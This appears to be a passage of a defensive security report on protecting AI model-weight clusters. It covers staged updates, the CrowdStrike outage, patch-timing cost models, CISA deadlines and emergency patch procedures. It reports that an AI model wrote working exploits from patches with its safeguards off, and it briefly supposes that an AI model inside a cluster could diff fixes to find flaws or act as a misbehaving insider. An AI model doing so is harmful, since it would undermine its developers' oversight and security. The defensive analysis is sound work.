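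The 3/n rule assumes that the remaining machines will face the same conditions as the tested ones, but an attacker can make those conditions differ. If malicious code waits until 1 March and engineers finish testing in February, it will not activate on any test machine, whether they test 300 or 3,000. The SolarWinds backdoor, which waited up to two weeks before activating and checked for signs of a test environment, could have stayed dormant through every stage in the plan above.

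Malicious code can also stay dormant until it reaches a particular machine. In 2018, attackers compromised ASUS Live Update, which came installed on most ASUS computers and automatically updated their drivers, firmware and applications. SecurityWeek's *Hijacked Software Update Utility Could Have Impacted Over 1 Million ASUS Users* reports that the attackers signed their version with a stolen ASUS certificate and targeted only about 600 machines. They identified these by MAC address, the hardware address of a network card, and stored only hashes of the addresses in the program. The attack ran from June to November, and nobody discovered it until the following January.

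If those 600 targets had been scattered at random among a million computers, a test group of 300 would have had about a one in six chance of including one. But an attacker who knows a developer's hardware addresses would target machines that hold weights, and a test laboratory might contain none of those machines.

Staging also protects less against theft than against crashes. A faulty driver that crashes 30 of 10,000 machines leaves the rest working, but a poisoned driver that reads the weights on those 30 may already have given the attacker a complete copy of the model. The early stages should therefore use machines without real weights for as long as possible.

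### Making test machines resemble the cluster

Test machines should have the same accelerators, network cards, firmware and container images as production machines, and similar machine names, user accounts and network addresses. Engineers can move the clock forward several months in an isolated test network, but expired certificates will break some software, and the attacker's code may compare the clock with other dates on the machine.

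Dummy weights made of random numbers can have the right file name, size and layout, but a program could detect them because trained weights have statistical patterns and a model with random weights produces nonsense. An openly published model is a better substitute. Engineers can store it under the real model's file names and in its format, and run ordinary training and text generation on it. If they cannot find one of similar size, they can cheaply train a model with the real model's architecture on public data.

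They can also leave convincing but useless passwords and access keys on the test machines. A legitimate driver would not need them, so any attempt to use them would be strong evidence of an attack.

An attacker who has a list of serial numbers or hardware addresses could still recognise a permanent test laboratory. To prevent this, engineers can choose a few machines from the cluster at random, erase the real weights and keys, load the dummy model and update those machines first. Their identifiers then match the ones that the malicious code checks for. A few machines cannot imitate everything about the cluster, such as the network traffic of ten thousand machines, but the attacker has to find a more unusual trigger.

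### What observers can see

| Sign | How to record it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected network connection | Capture traffic on separate equipment | Licence check or crash report |
| New process, meaning a program that starts running | Log every process as it starts | New helper program |
| Changed file | Compare digests from before and after | Log, cache or announced new file |

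A new helper program needs only a short explanation if the release notes list it, but a full investigation if it opens a file of dummy weights.

Security agents can record much of this. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) notes that a program in the Windows kernel can see processes start and files change, and can stop a malicious process or file. Programs outside the kernel have traditionally seen less. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist quoted by Channel Dive, warns that one may learn about a short-lived process too late to stop it.

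A poisoned library running inside the training program can read the weights directly without producing any of these signs. Engineers would see something only when the code tried to send the weights out or alter the results.

### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

Staging works only if the customer controls every update that can change how a machine behaves. CrowdStrike's customers lacked that control over Falcon, the company's security agent. Falcon's sensor runs partly in the Windows kernel and received two kinds of update.

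CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers had full control over new versions of the sensor. They could run the newest version (N) on some machines and stay one or two versions behind (N-1 or N-2) on others. But CrowdStrike also sent channel files, which defined the suspicious behaviour the sensor looked for, directly from its cloud to the sensors so that it could respond quickly to new attacks. Customers could not hold these files back.

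The fault began with sensor version 7.11, released on 28 February 2024. This version added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows feature for passing data between programs. CrowdStrike found that the definition of the new detection method listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

Nobody noticed, because the early detection rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. The company's 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there. The feature passed a stress test on 5 March, and four sets of rules then worked normally on customers' machines.

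At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules. One required a particular value in the 21st field. The program that checked new rules expected 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached memory it could not use, and crashed. Because this code ran in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected machines that had been switched off, but many others kept crashing during restart before they could fetch the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*, 2024), less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. Channel Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows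 sensors to be online again.

Staying behind on sensor versions probably helped almost nobody, because customers who staged the sensor software still received its instructions all at once. The normal sensor track gets about ten new versions a year, according to Mount Holyoke College's staff guide, *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*. By July, version 7.11 was nearly five months old, so even most customers at N-2 would have been running it or a newer version.

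CrowdStrike's description of a channel file as configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver" is technically correct, but data can crash the program that reads it or change what the program does. A developer should therefore put detection rules, settings and other data files through the same stages as programs.

A first group of ten varied machines, observed for an hour, would almost certainly have revealed the problem. The mismatch was present on every machine with an affected version, and the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of relevant activity. CrowdStrike released new sensor versions in stages, starting with its own computers, but did not stage the channel files.

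### What changed afterwards

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading it, and began testing every new set of rules. It also introduced staged releases with a wait at each stage. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can now set different schedules for test systems and critical machines, or pin a specific version of the rules. If a sensor detects repeated crashes, it switches the machine into a safe mode.

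These settings better protect customers from honest mistakes by CrowdStrike. They may do less against an attacker inside the company, because CrowdStrike's cloud service delivers the files and helps apply the customer's schedule. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to ignore a pin. A customer who wants protection from the vendor needs a block that the vendor cannot change, such as a firewall or an air gap.

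Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security vendors in its antivirus partner programme to release updates gradually, to successive groups, and to monitor the results. It also announced quick machine recovery, which lets Microsoft send repairs to computers that cannot start normally. This feature would have helped in July 2024, but it is another way for a vendor to change a machine. Microsoft left it off by default in business editions of Windows, where administrators decide whether to enable it.

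The larger project is to move security products out of the kernel, so that a fault in one is less likely to crash the whole machine. Microsoft announced in *What's next* on 17 November 2026 that the Windows 11 platform needed for this was generally available. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support it in products by the end of the year, and CrowdStrike in early 2027. CrowdStrike says it will use the platform to "augment" its protection in the kernel, which suggests it will keep some code there.

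This work is of limited use to AI developers because their clusters mostly run Linux. Moving an agent out of the kernel also does more to prevent crashes than theft, since an agent with permission to inspect every file can read the weights wherever it runs.

### Rented clouds

In a rented cloud, the provider updates the hypervisor (the program that divides a physical server into virtual machines) and the firmware beneath it. The provider also runs the control plane, the software that creates machines and decides what runs on them. A compromised hypervisor can generally read an ordinary virtual machine's memory, including any model weights in it, and a compromised Kubernetes control plane can start a container with administrator rights on every machine.

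Providers stage these updates themselves. CISA describes how an online service can update a small share of its servers first, or send only some of its traffic to the new version. The customer does not choose which servers go first, and usually never sees the update file or its digest. An AI developer could be in the first group without knowing it.

The three largest clouds let customers influence the timing of some updates:

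| Provider | Host maintenance | Managed Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Customers can move some scheduled restarts to another time before a deadline | Customers choose when to adopt a new minor version until support for the old one ends |
| Microsoft | Customers who rent a whole physical server can postpone most host updates for up to 35 days | Customers can schedule maintenance windows |
| Google | Most virtual machines move to another server while running; those with accelerators usually have to stop, after advance notice | Customers can set maintenance windows and block upgrades for limited periods |

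These options mainly prevent interruptions. None of them lets a customer examine a hypervisor update or refuse it permanently, and the providers install many smaller fixes without asking. A 35-day delay works as a waiting period, but the customer cannot use the time to test the update.

An air gap does not necessarily give the customer more control over updates. Amazon and Microsoft operate cloud regions for the US government's classified work that have no connection to the internet. The providers' own security-cleared staff bring in and install the updates, and users still depend on the provider's choice of software and schedule.

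Other products run in the customer's own building. Google sells an air-gapped version of its Distributed Cloud, and Microsoft's Azure Local has a disconnected mode. For these, an operator downloads a signed update package, carries it in and decides when to install it. If the developer is the operator, it can try the package on a second, smaller installation first. But the software remains largely closed, and the developer cannot postpone updates forever because the vendor supports only fairly recent versions.

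### Managed services, licence servers and updating agents

The vendor of a managed service, such as a rented database or monitoring system, can change it at any time without sending the customer anything. The customer's engineers may notice only that it behaves differently. A cluster that holds model weights should not depend on a managed service that runs elsewhere, because the vendor can change its behaviour and because using it requires an outside connection.

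Some commercial software must regularly check in with a licence server to keep running. If the vendor runs that server, the software needs an outbound connection, and the vendor can stop the software from working by accident or on purpose. Many vendors offer a licence file or a server that customers can host themselves. NVIDIA, for example, provides such a server for its licensed accelerator software. A local server removes the need for an outbound connection, but it is another closed program that needs updates, and engineers have to renew its licences before they expire.

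Self-updating programs are easier to overlook. Server makers and hardware vendors supply utilities that check for new firmware and drivers, as ASUS Live Update did, and a single setup command can install such a utility. Engineers can find these programs by running a new machine on an isolated test network for a few weeks and recording every address it tries to contact.

### Choices for a weight-holding cluster

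The safest choice is to remove the component. A training server rarely needs a vendor's update utility, and the developer can run its own Kubernetes control plane. Security agents are harder to give up because they help detect intruders. Linux's own tools can record new processes, file access and connections, but someone has to write and maintain the rules that interpret those records. This is manageable for a small set of machines that run only approved software, since any other software is suspicious.

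If the cluster needs the component, the developer can demand control over its updates before signing the contract. CISA already advises vendors to let customers control the deployment schedule, which makes this a reasonable request. A useful contract would require that:

- the customer decides when to install programs, detection rules and settings alike
- every update is available as a file, with its digest and release notes
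- the product keeps working without contact with the vendor
- the customer can stay on an older version for an agreed time without losing support or warranty
- the vendor announces any new way of updating the product before switching it on

Mount Holyoke says that CrowdStrike recommends staying within two versions of the newest sensor for coverage under its breach warranty. Before buying, the developer should test the vendor's promises by running the product on a disconnected network with the clock moved forward to see what stops working.

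Blocking the update channel gives the developer control over updates even if the vendor refuses to provide it. An air gap blocks the channel automatically, and staff can then bring in the vendor's files through the mirror and stage them like any others. Some products can be updated this way, while others accept updates only from the vendor's cloud and become less useful over time. A security agent with year-old rules will miss newer malware, and CISA cautions that customers who stay on old versions may also miss security fixes.

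When a developer has to accept a component whose updates it cannot stage, most often on rented machines, it can limit what that component can access. Some cloud machines encrypt their memory so that the hypervisor cannot read it, although the developer still has to trust the processor's maker and its closed firmware. Engineers can also keep vendor-controlled agents off the machines that hold weights and use them to monitor the surrounding network instead. For weights that a state would want to steal, owning the hardware is the better choice because the developer can then decide when the hypervisor and most firmware change.

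## The cost of delayed patches and the design of emergency exceptions

Most controls that keep out poisoned releases take time. Suppose a developer waits seven days before accepting a release, delivers approved files to the cluster once a week, and then installs them in stages over 18 days. The last machine may not get the release until 32 days after publication. The time from the release of a security fix to its installation on the machines that need it is called patch latency. Until a machine is patched, anyone who can reach it can exploit the flaw.

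### Weighing the two risks

A developer can compare the danger of installing too early with the danger of installing too late by estimating the yearly loss from each. If it waits d days before installing every release, then

expected loss = P × S(d) × A + F × E(d) × B

- P is the number of poisoned releases per year that the machines would install with no waiting period.
- S(d) is the share of poisoned releases still undetected after d days.
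- F is the number of serious flaws per year in the software the machines run.
- E(d) is the chance that an attacker exploits one of these flaws on these machines between the release of the fix and day d.
- A is the damage from a poisoned release, and B is the damage from an exploited flaw.

A longer wait reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when one more day would add as much risk from unpatched flaws as it removes from poisoned releases. E(d) leaves out attacks that happen before a fix exists, because no patching schedule can prevent those.

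Beattie, Arnold and colleagues published the first model of this kind in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002). They studied patches that break things by accident, but the trade-off is the same. They examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public vulnerability database. Patches existed for 112 of them, and vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches. The median time before the vendor announced a problem was 17.5 days. The curve of these discoveries bent at 10 and 30 days, so they recommended patching at one of those two points.

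Those delays are now only of historical interest. They are based on 20 faulty patches, and Beattie and colleagues had no good data on how quickly attackers broke into unpatched machines. They also told administrators to patch when the two risks are equal, though the total risk may be lowest at another time. But they did anticipate the free-rider objection to waiting periods, noting in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everybody followed it.

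### An internet-facing server and an isolated cluster

The two cases below show how the best delay depends on who can reach the machine. Every input is an assumption. The values of S(d) at 1, 7 and 30 days come from Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware, and those at 3 and 14 days are guesses between those values.

- Without a waiting period, each system would install one poisoned release every ten years.
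- Each system has four serious flaws a year.
- The chance that an attacker exploits an unpatched flaw on the server rises from 2 percent by the first day to 30 percent by the thirtieth.
- On the cluster, each of these chances is a hundredth as large, because the attacker needs somebody or something inside already.
- A successful attack of either kind costs $1 million on the server and $100 million on the cluster.

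| Wait in days | S(d) | E(d) on the server | Server's yearly loss | Cluster's yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 0.24 | 2% | $104,000 | $2.5 million |
| 3 | 0.20 | 5% | $220,000 | $2.2 million |
| 7 | 0.17 | 10% | $417,000 | $2.1 million |
| 14 | 0.14 | 18% | $734,000 | $2.1 million |
| 30 | 0.10 | 30% | $1,210,000 | $2.2 million |

Under these assumptions, the server's expected loss is lowest with no wait, and a seven-day wait would quadruple it. The cluster benefits greatly from waiting. Its expected loss is lowest at about seven days, but any wait from 3 to 30 days keeps the loss within 5 percent of that minimum.

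The best wait for the cluster is sensitive to the assumption that exploitation is a hundred times less likely there. The best wait in the table would be one day if exploitation were only ten times less likely, and 30 days if it were a thousand times less likely. No developer can measure this number, since it depends mostly on whether a hostile person or program is already inside.

If half of all poisoned releases stay undetected for longer than anyone could wait, the cluster's best delay falls to about three days and its yearly loss rises to $6.2 million. About $5 million of that loss comes from releases that no waiting period would stop.

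The model also applies the same delay to every release, which is wasteful. Most releases don't fix a serious flaw. A developer can wait several weeks to install those and reserve a faster route for the few that do.

### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, measures the time from the release of a fix to the first known exploitation of the flaw. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, meaning that exploitation came a day before the fix on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

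The mean time from a fix's release to exploitation can be negative because attackers exploit some flaws, called zero-days, before a fix exists. Suppose they exploit one flaw 30 days before its fix, another 5 days before, and a third 14 days after. The mean is −7 days, yet a customer who installed the third fix within a week would have been safe from that attack. Fast patching is therefore still useful when the mean is negative, but a negative mean does imply that patching alone, however fast, cannot protect a machine that attackers can reach.

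Attackers still often start exploiting a flaw only after its fix is released. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that this happened with 41 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023, and that exploitation was most likely to begin within a month of the fix. Flaws that are already being exploited also attract more attackers once a fix is public. At least two groups used a flaw in SharePoint Server before Microsoft fixed it in July 2025, and three more used it afterwards.

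Mandiant's figure is a poor guide to E(d) for an isolated cluster. Kutscher gives it while discussing VPN devices and routers at the edge of a network, and the three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most in 2025 were all in internet-facing servers. The mean also leaves out flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. In *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that period.

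Other measures give very different times. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) gives a median of 5 days for 2025, down from 8.5. Rapid7 looked at high-severity flaws and measured the time until they entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list kept by CISA. VulnCheck uses its own list, and a third of the new entries concerned content management systems, website software that a training cluster has no reason to run. Exploitation is getting faster by both measures, but a developer cannot use either median as the value of E(d) for its own machines.

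### How long organisations take to patch

Most organisations take longer to patch than any sensible waiting period would require. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on their systems listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. In 31 percent of breaches, attackers first got in by exploiting a flaw, which was more common than any other method.

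The main cause seems to be the volume of work. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, the median organisation had 16 KEV flaws to fix, up from 11 a year earlier. The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion records of individual fixes. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of these cases were still open after 28 days, up from 27 percent, although the median time from detection to repair stayed at 9 days. That is much shorter than Verizon's median of 43 days, probably because Qualys counts each affected machine separately, while a full fix has to reach every machine in the organisation.

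Qualys sells tools for automated patching, and Abbasi concludes that only automation can close the gap. But a cluster that holds model weights runs a small and fairly uniform set of software, so a developer can instead reduce the workload by removing programs and have a few people examine the urgent fixes that remain.

Maintainers release some security fixes without labelling them as such. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that projects that use Java libraries usually miss the chance to install a fix before the flaw becomes public, because they update on a routine schedule and do not know that the release matters. Other flaws became public weeks or months before users had a fixed version. An emergency path helps in neither case, because operators either do not know that they need it or have no fix to install.

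### AI models that turn patches into exploits

Once a vendor releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version. This used to take an expert days or weeks.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (2026). They chose 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and gave each model the source code changes and the program before and after the fix. The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, crashed the old version using 14 of the 18 flaws. It wrote working exploits for 8, the first in just under an hour and all 8 in roughly 12 hours. An automatic grader accepted an exploit only if it could read a secret file through the old version and not through the fixed one.

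A second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish the kernel's source code, so the models worked from the compiled files and Microsoft's short advisories. Mythos Preview produced 8 complete exploits, each of which gave a user with few rights full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model triggered 13 of those 14, so a developer should not postpone a fix just because the vendor considers an attack difficult.

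These tests covered only one stage of an attack. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues tested Firefox's code engine without the rest of the browser, and they ran the public models with their safeguards off. Even so, the model's speed is a problem for anyone who patches slowly. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of an organisation's devices, and the model finished all eight Windows exploits in much less time than that.

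An air gap keeps most people who could write such an exploit away from the cluster. But the Windows flaws all turn limited access to a machine into complete control, which is what an insider or an earlier intruder would want. Linux clusters have similar flaws, and attackers can read the source code of most Linux fixes.

Once a fix arrives on the cluster's internal mirror, any program that can read the mirror, including an AI model that the developer is running there, can compare the fix with the installed version to look for the flaw it repairs. Staff should therefore keep releases in quarantine outside the air gap during the waiting period, and install a fix soon after it crosses.

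AI models can also find previously unknown flaws. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview finding and exploiting such flaws in real open-source programs. So far, these discoveries have led to many more fixes than attacks. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for only 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools (1.3 percent), although many of these flaws are recent and attackers may not have got to them yet. The immediate effect is that the developer has more fixes to sort and a greater need for a rule that picks out the urgent ones.

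### CISA's deadlines of June 2026

CISA (2026) issued such a rule for US federal agencies on 10 June, in Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The deadline for each fix depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can people without authorisation reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it?
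- Does the flaw give an attacker total control of the software, or reveal everything on the system?

The deadlines below are from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to the directive.

| In the KEV catalogue? | Automatable? | Total control? | Publicly exposed | Not publicly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 60 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 14 days | Next upgrade |
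| No | Yes | No | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 60 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 3 days, with a search for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days, with a search for intruders | 3 days, with a search for intruders |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. The search for intruders is included because fixing a flaw does not remove anyone who has already used it.

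CISA treats isolation as a partial substitute for fast patching. Internet exposure changes the deadline in six of the eight rows. An agency can move a fix to a later deadline by taking the machine off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

The directive is meant to free up time for the worst flaws by letting agencies postpone the rest. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day class and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expected three-day deadlines to be more frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The 180 days agencies were given to comply end in early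 December 2026, so it is too soon to know who was right.

### Deadlines for a cluster that outsiders cannot reach

CISA's rules do not bind AI developers, but the agency encourages other organisations to adopt them. Since outsiders cannot reach a cluster holding model weights over a public network, the last column of the table would apply. The developer would have 14 days to patch most flaws in the KEV catalogue and at least 60 days for flaws outside it. RAND's SL3 measures are stricter and allow seven days for any critical update to a production system. A 14-day deadline would give reviewers time to examine most urgent fixes properly, and a seven-day waiting period would fit within it.

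An insider, or malicious code from an earlier poisoned release, can exploit a flaw without a public network. CISA's table partly allows for this by keeping a three-day deadline for the worst known flaws even on unexposed machines. But the catalogue can list only exploitation that somebody has noticed, so it might never include an exploit that a state attacker used in one cluster. The question about automation is also less relevant to the cluster because it mainly identifies flaws suited to mass attacks.

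The objection does not justify treating the cluster like an internet-facing server. Anyone on the internet can attack such a server, but a flaw in the cluster helps only an attacker who is already inside and doesn't yet have the access the flaw would give. A state attacker with its own zero-days may not need the flaw. Fast patching mostly stops intruders who have to rely on public flaws, such as a disgruntled employee or a misbehaving AI model.

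A better approach is to replace CISA's question about public exposure with one about what an insider would gain. The deadlines below are only a suggestion.

| Flaw | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Lets an ordinary user or a confined program take control of a machine that holds weights | 3 days |
| Affects the machines that receive deliveries, serve updates or limit outbound data | 3 days |
| Lets a malicious data file take over the program that reads it | 14 days, or 3 if that program can access weights |
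| Useful only to someone who can already read the weights | Next monthly refresh |
| Affects a feature that the developer has removed or disabled | Next upgrade |

The second row matters because an attacker inside the cluster still has to get data past the machines at the boundary, which are the last obstacle. Flaws in the first two rows also call for a search for intruders before anyone installs the fix.

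### Designing the emergency path

The routine process cannot meet a three-day deadline, so the developer needs an emergency procedure that lets an urgent fix skip or shorten the normal controls. The developer should write this procedure in advance, when nobody is under pressure to drop the slowest check.

Only a few named people should be able to open the emergency path. One member of the security team can propose a fix, somebody from another team can approve it, and a third person can install it. Engineers who just want a newer version of a library should have no role in this process. Each approval should require a physical device, cover one file identified by its digest, and expire after three days.

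The developer should never relax these rules to get a fix out faster, because an attacker with stolen credentials would then have less to overcome.

| Control | Routine update | Emergency fix |
|---|---|---|
| Digest and signature checks | Always | Always |
| Approval by two people | Always | Always |
| Proof that the flaw is real | Not needed | Always |
| Malware scan | Always | Always |
| Waiting period | 7 to 30 days | None beyond the time the other checks take |
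| Review of changes | Every changed line | Every changed line, but from a smaller set of changes |
| Independent rebuild | Before installation | Before installation if it takes hours, otherwise within a week |
| Transfer across the air gap | Weekly delivery | Extra delivery with the same checks |
| Test machines | 3 days | A few hours |
| Staged rollout | About two weeks | One day, still in stages |

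Checking digests and signatures takes minutes, so skipping these steps saves little. The developer saves time mainly by shortening the waiting period and the rollout. Even a very short first stage is worth keeping, because running CrowdStrike's faulty July 2024 file on ten machines for an hour would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

Reviewers can work faster if they have less to read. Suppose the cluster runs version 2.3 of a library and the fix first appears in version 2.6. Installing 2.6 would bring in every change since 2.3. Engineers can instead backport the fix, which means copying it alone into version 2.3 and rebuilding the library, as Linux distributors routinely do. The fix may be only 20 lines long, so two people can each read it closely within the hour.

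A developer that builds its software from source can sometimes apply a fix before its official release. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time between a fix appearing in the public source code and its release to users was 19 days. Attackers can read the same code, so waiting for the release gives them that time to exploit the flaw.

For closed drivers and firmware, the developer cannot backport fixes and has to accept the vendor's whole file. It should therefore run the update longer on the test machines, compare the old and new files, and rely more on temporary measures.

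### The first three days

CISA published guidance with the directive on what agencies should do in the hours after a flaw enters the KEV catalogue. Inside Privacy summarises it, and a developer could adapt it as follows:

1. Within 2 hours, the security team decides whether the flaw qualifies for the emergency path and which machines have it. The team communicates over a system that an intruder in the cluster could not read.
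2. Within 24 hours, staff save evidence from the affected machines, including the contents of memory, and then install the fix. Restarting a machine first would erase its memory.
3. Between 6 and 24 hours, they isolate any machine that shows signs of intrusion.
4. By 48 hours, investigators have started looking for unauthorised access, hidden programs and attempts to collect data.
5. By 72 hours, they report what happened and what to do next.

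CISA wrote this schedule for connected networks, and in an air-gapped cluster the fix may not arrive until the third day. The saved memory may contain the model weights, so it should stay inside the air gap, on encrypted storage that only the investigators can open.

### Temporary measures

The developer can often keep attackers from exploiting a flaw before the fix is ready. If the flaw is in a kernel module that the cluster does not need, engineers can prevent the module from loading. They can also block a network port, suspend ordinary users' accounts, or move the weights off the affected machines until the fix arrives. None of these measures brings in outside code, so an attacker cannot use them to deliver a poisoned release.

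These measures are also fast enough to help against AI-written exploits. If an intruder can exploit a flaw within hours of the fix becoming public, cutting the wait to patch from seven days to three helps very little, while disabling the affected feature on the first day ends the exposure almost immediately.

Beattie and colleagues left temporary shutdowns out of their model, arguing that anyone who can do without a service when an update appears should probably not be running it. This is good advice for features that nobody uses. But a cluster may be able to do without a feature for three days and not for a year, so a temporary shutdown can still make sense.

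Temporary measures are also risky, because an attacker could publish false advice that persuades staff to disable a protection. Two people should approve each measure, as they would a fix. Each measure also needs an end date, since people tend to forget a setting that causes no trouble.

### Reviewing the fix afterwards

Once an emergency fix is running, it should still go through all the checks it skipped. Reviewers finish the independent rebuild. When the normal waiting period would have ended, staff repeat the usual checks. If the publisher has withdrawn the file, they treat the machines running it as possibly compromised until they know why.

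Engineers should keep the previous version ready for at least a month. In Beattie and colleagues' old sample, vendors later revised or withdrew 18 percent of security patches, and half of those problems took more than two weeks to appear. Vendors test more thoroughly now, but a rushed fix is still more likely than most releases to need correcting.

The developer should count how often it uses the emergency exception. A cluster with little software might need it a few times a year. If staff use it every week, either the criteria are too loose or the routine process is so slow that people use the exception to avoid it.

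### False security fixes

An attacker who knows about the emergency path can try to use it, and if they can make any release look urgent, the waiting period gives no protection against them. The path would add very little risk if poisoned releases were scattered at random. Under the earlier assumptions, if a cluster takes in 720 updates a year and 5 skip the wait, the path would let in about one extra poisoned release every 1,700 years. The risk is higher when attackers deliberately target the path.

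The crudest method is to steal a maintainer's account and describe the malicious version as a critical security fix. This may fool a person who reads the release notes, but it does not trigger a security update from Dependabot. Dependabot proposes one only when GitHub's advisory database lists the installed version as vulnerable, and GitHub's staff review the advisories it uses. It then selects the lowest version that fixes the flaw.

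A release can be malicious even when the advisory behind it is real. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, both skip their waiting periods for security updates, so they may propose a fixed version that is only minutes old. If an attacker controls the project's build service when the maintainers publish a genuine fix, customers will hurry to install a malicious file because the advisory is real. A state attacker that knows of an unreported flaw could choose when this happens by reporting the flaw to the maintainers and waiting for them to build the fix.

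Package managers such as pip and pnpm enforce a waiting period based only on a release's age, so an engineer who needs a new fix has to override it. In pnpm, users can list exceptions. Each exception should name the exact version, because an exception for the whole package would also let in every later release, including a poisoned one.

Beattie and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that an administrator has to check whether a patch is genuine, and suggested using digital signatures. A signature does not help if the attacker controls the publisher's account or build service. Reading several announcements may not help either, because security news sites and vulnerability databases often repeat what the maintainers wrote.

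Testing the claim is more reliable. Engineers can write a small program that triggers the flaw, then check that it crashes the old version but not the new one. Xiao and colleagues' grader used the same comparison. The same models that help attackers also make this test cheap. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the 21 Windows flaws within six hours for about $2,200 in total, or some $120 each. The developer should run the test on an isolated machine, because writing a working trigger is most of the work of writing an exploit.

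A successful test proves that the release fixes a real flaw, but it cannot show that the release contains nothing else. Reviewers still have to account for every other changed line, and they should leave those lines out wherever they can backport the fix.
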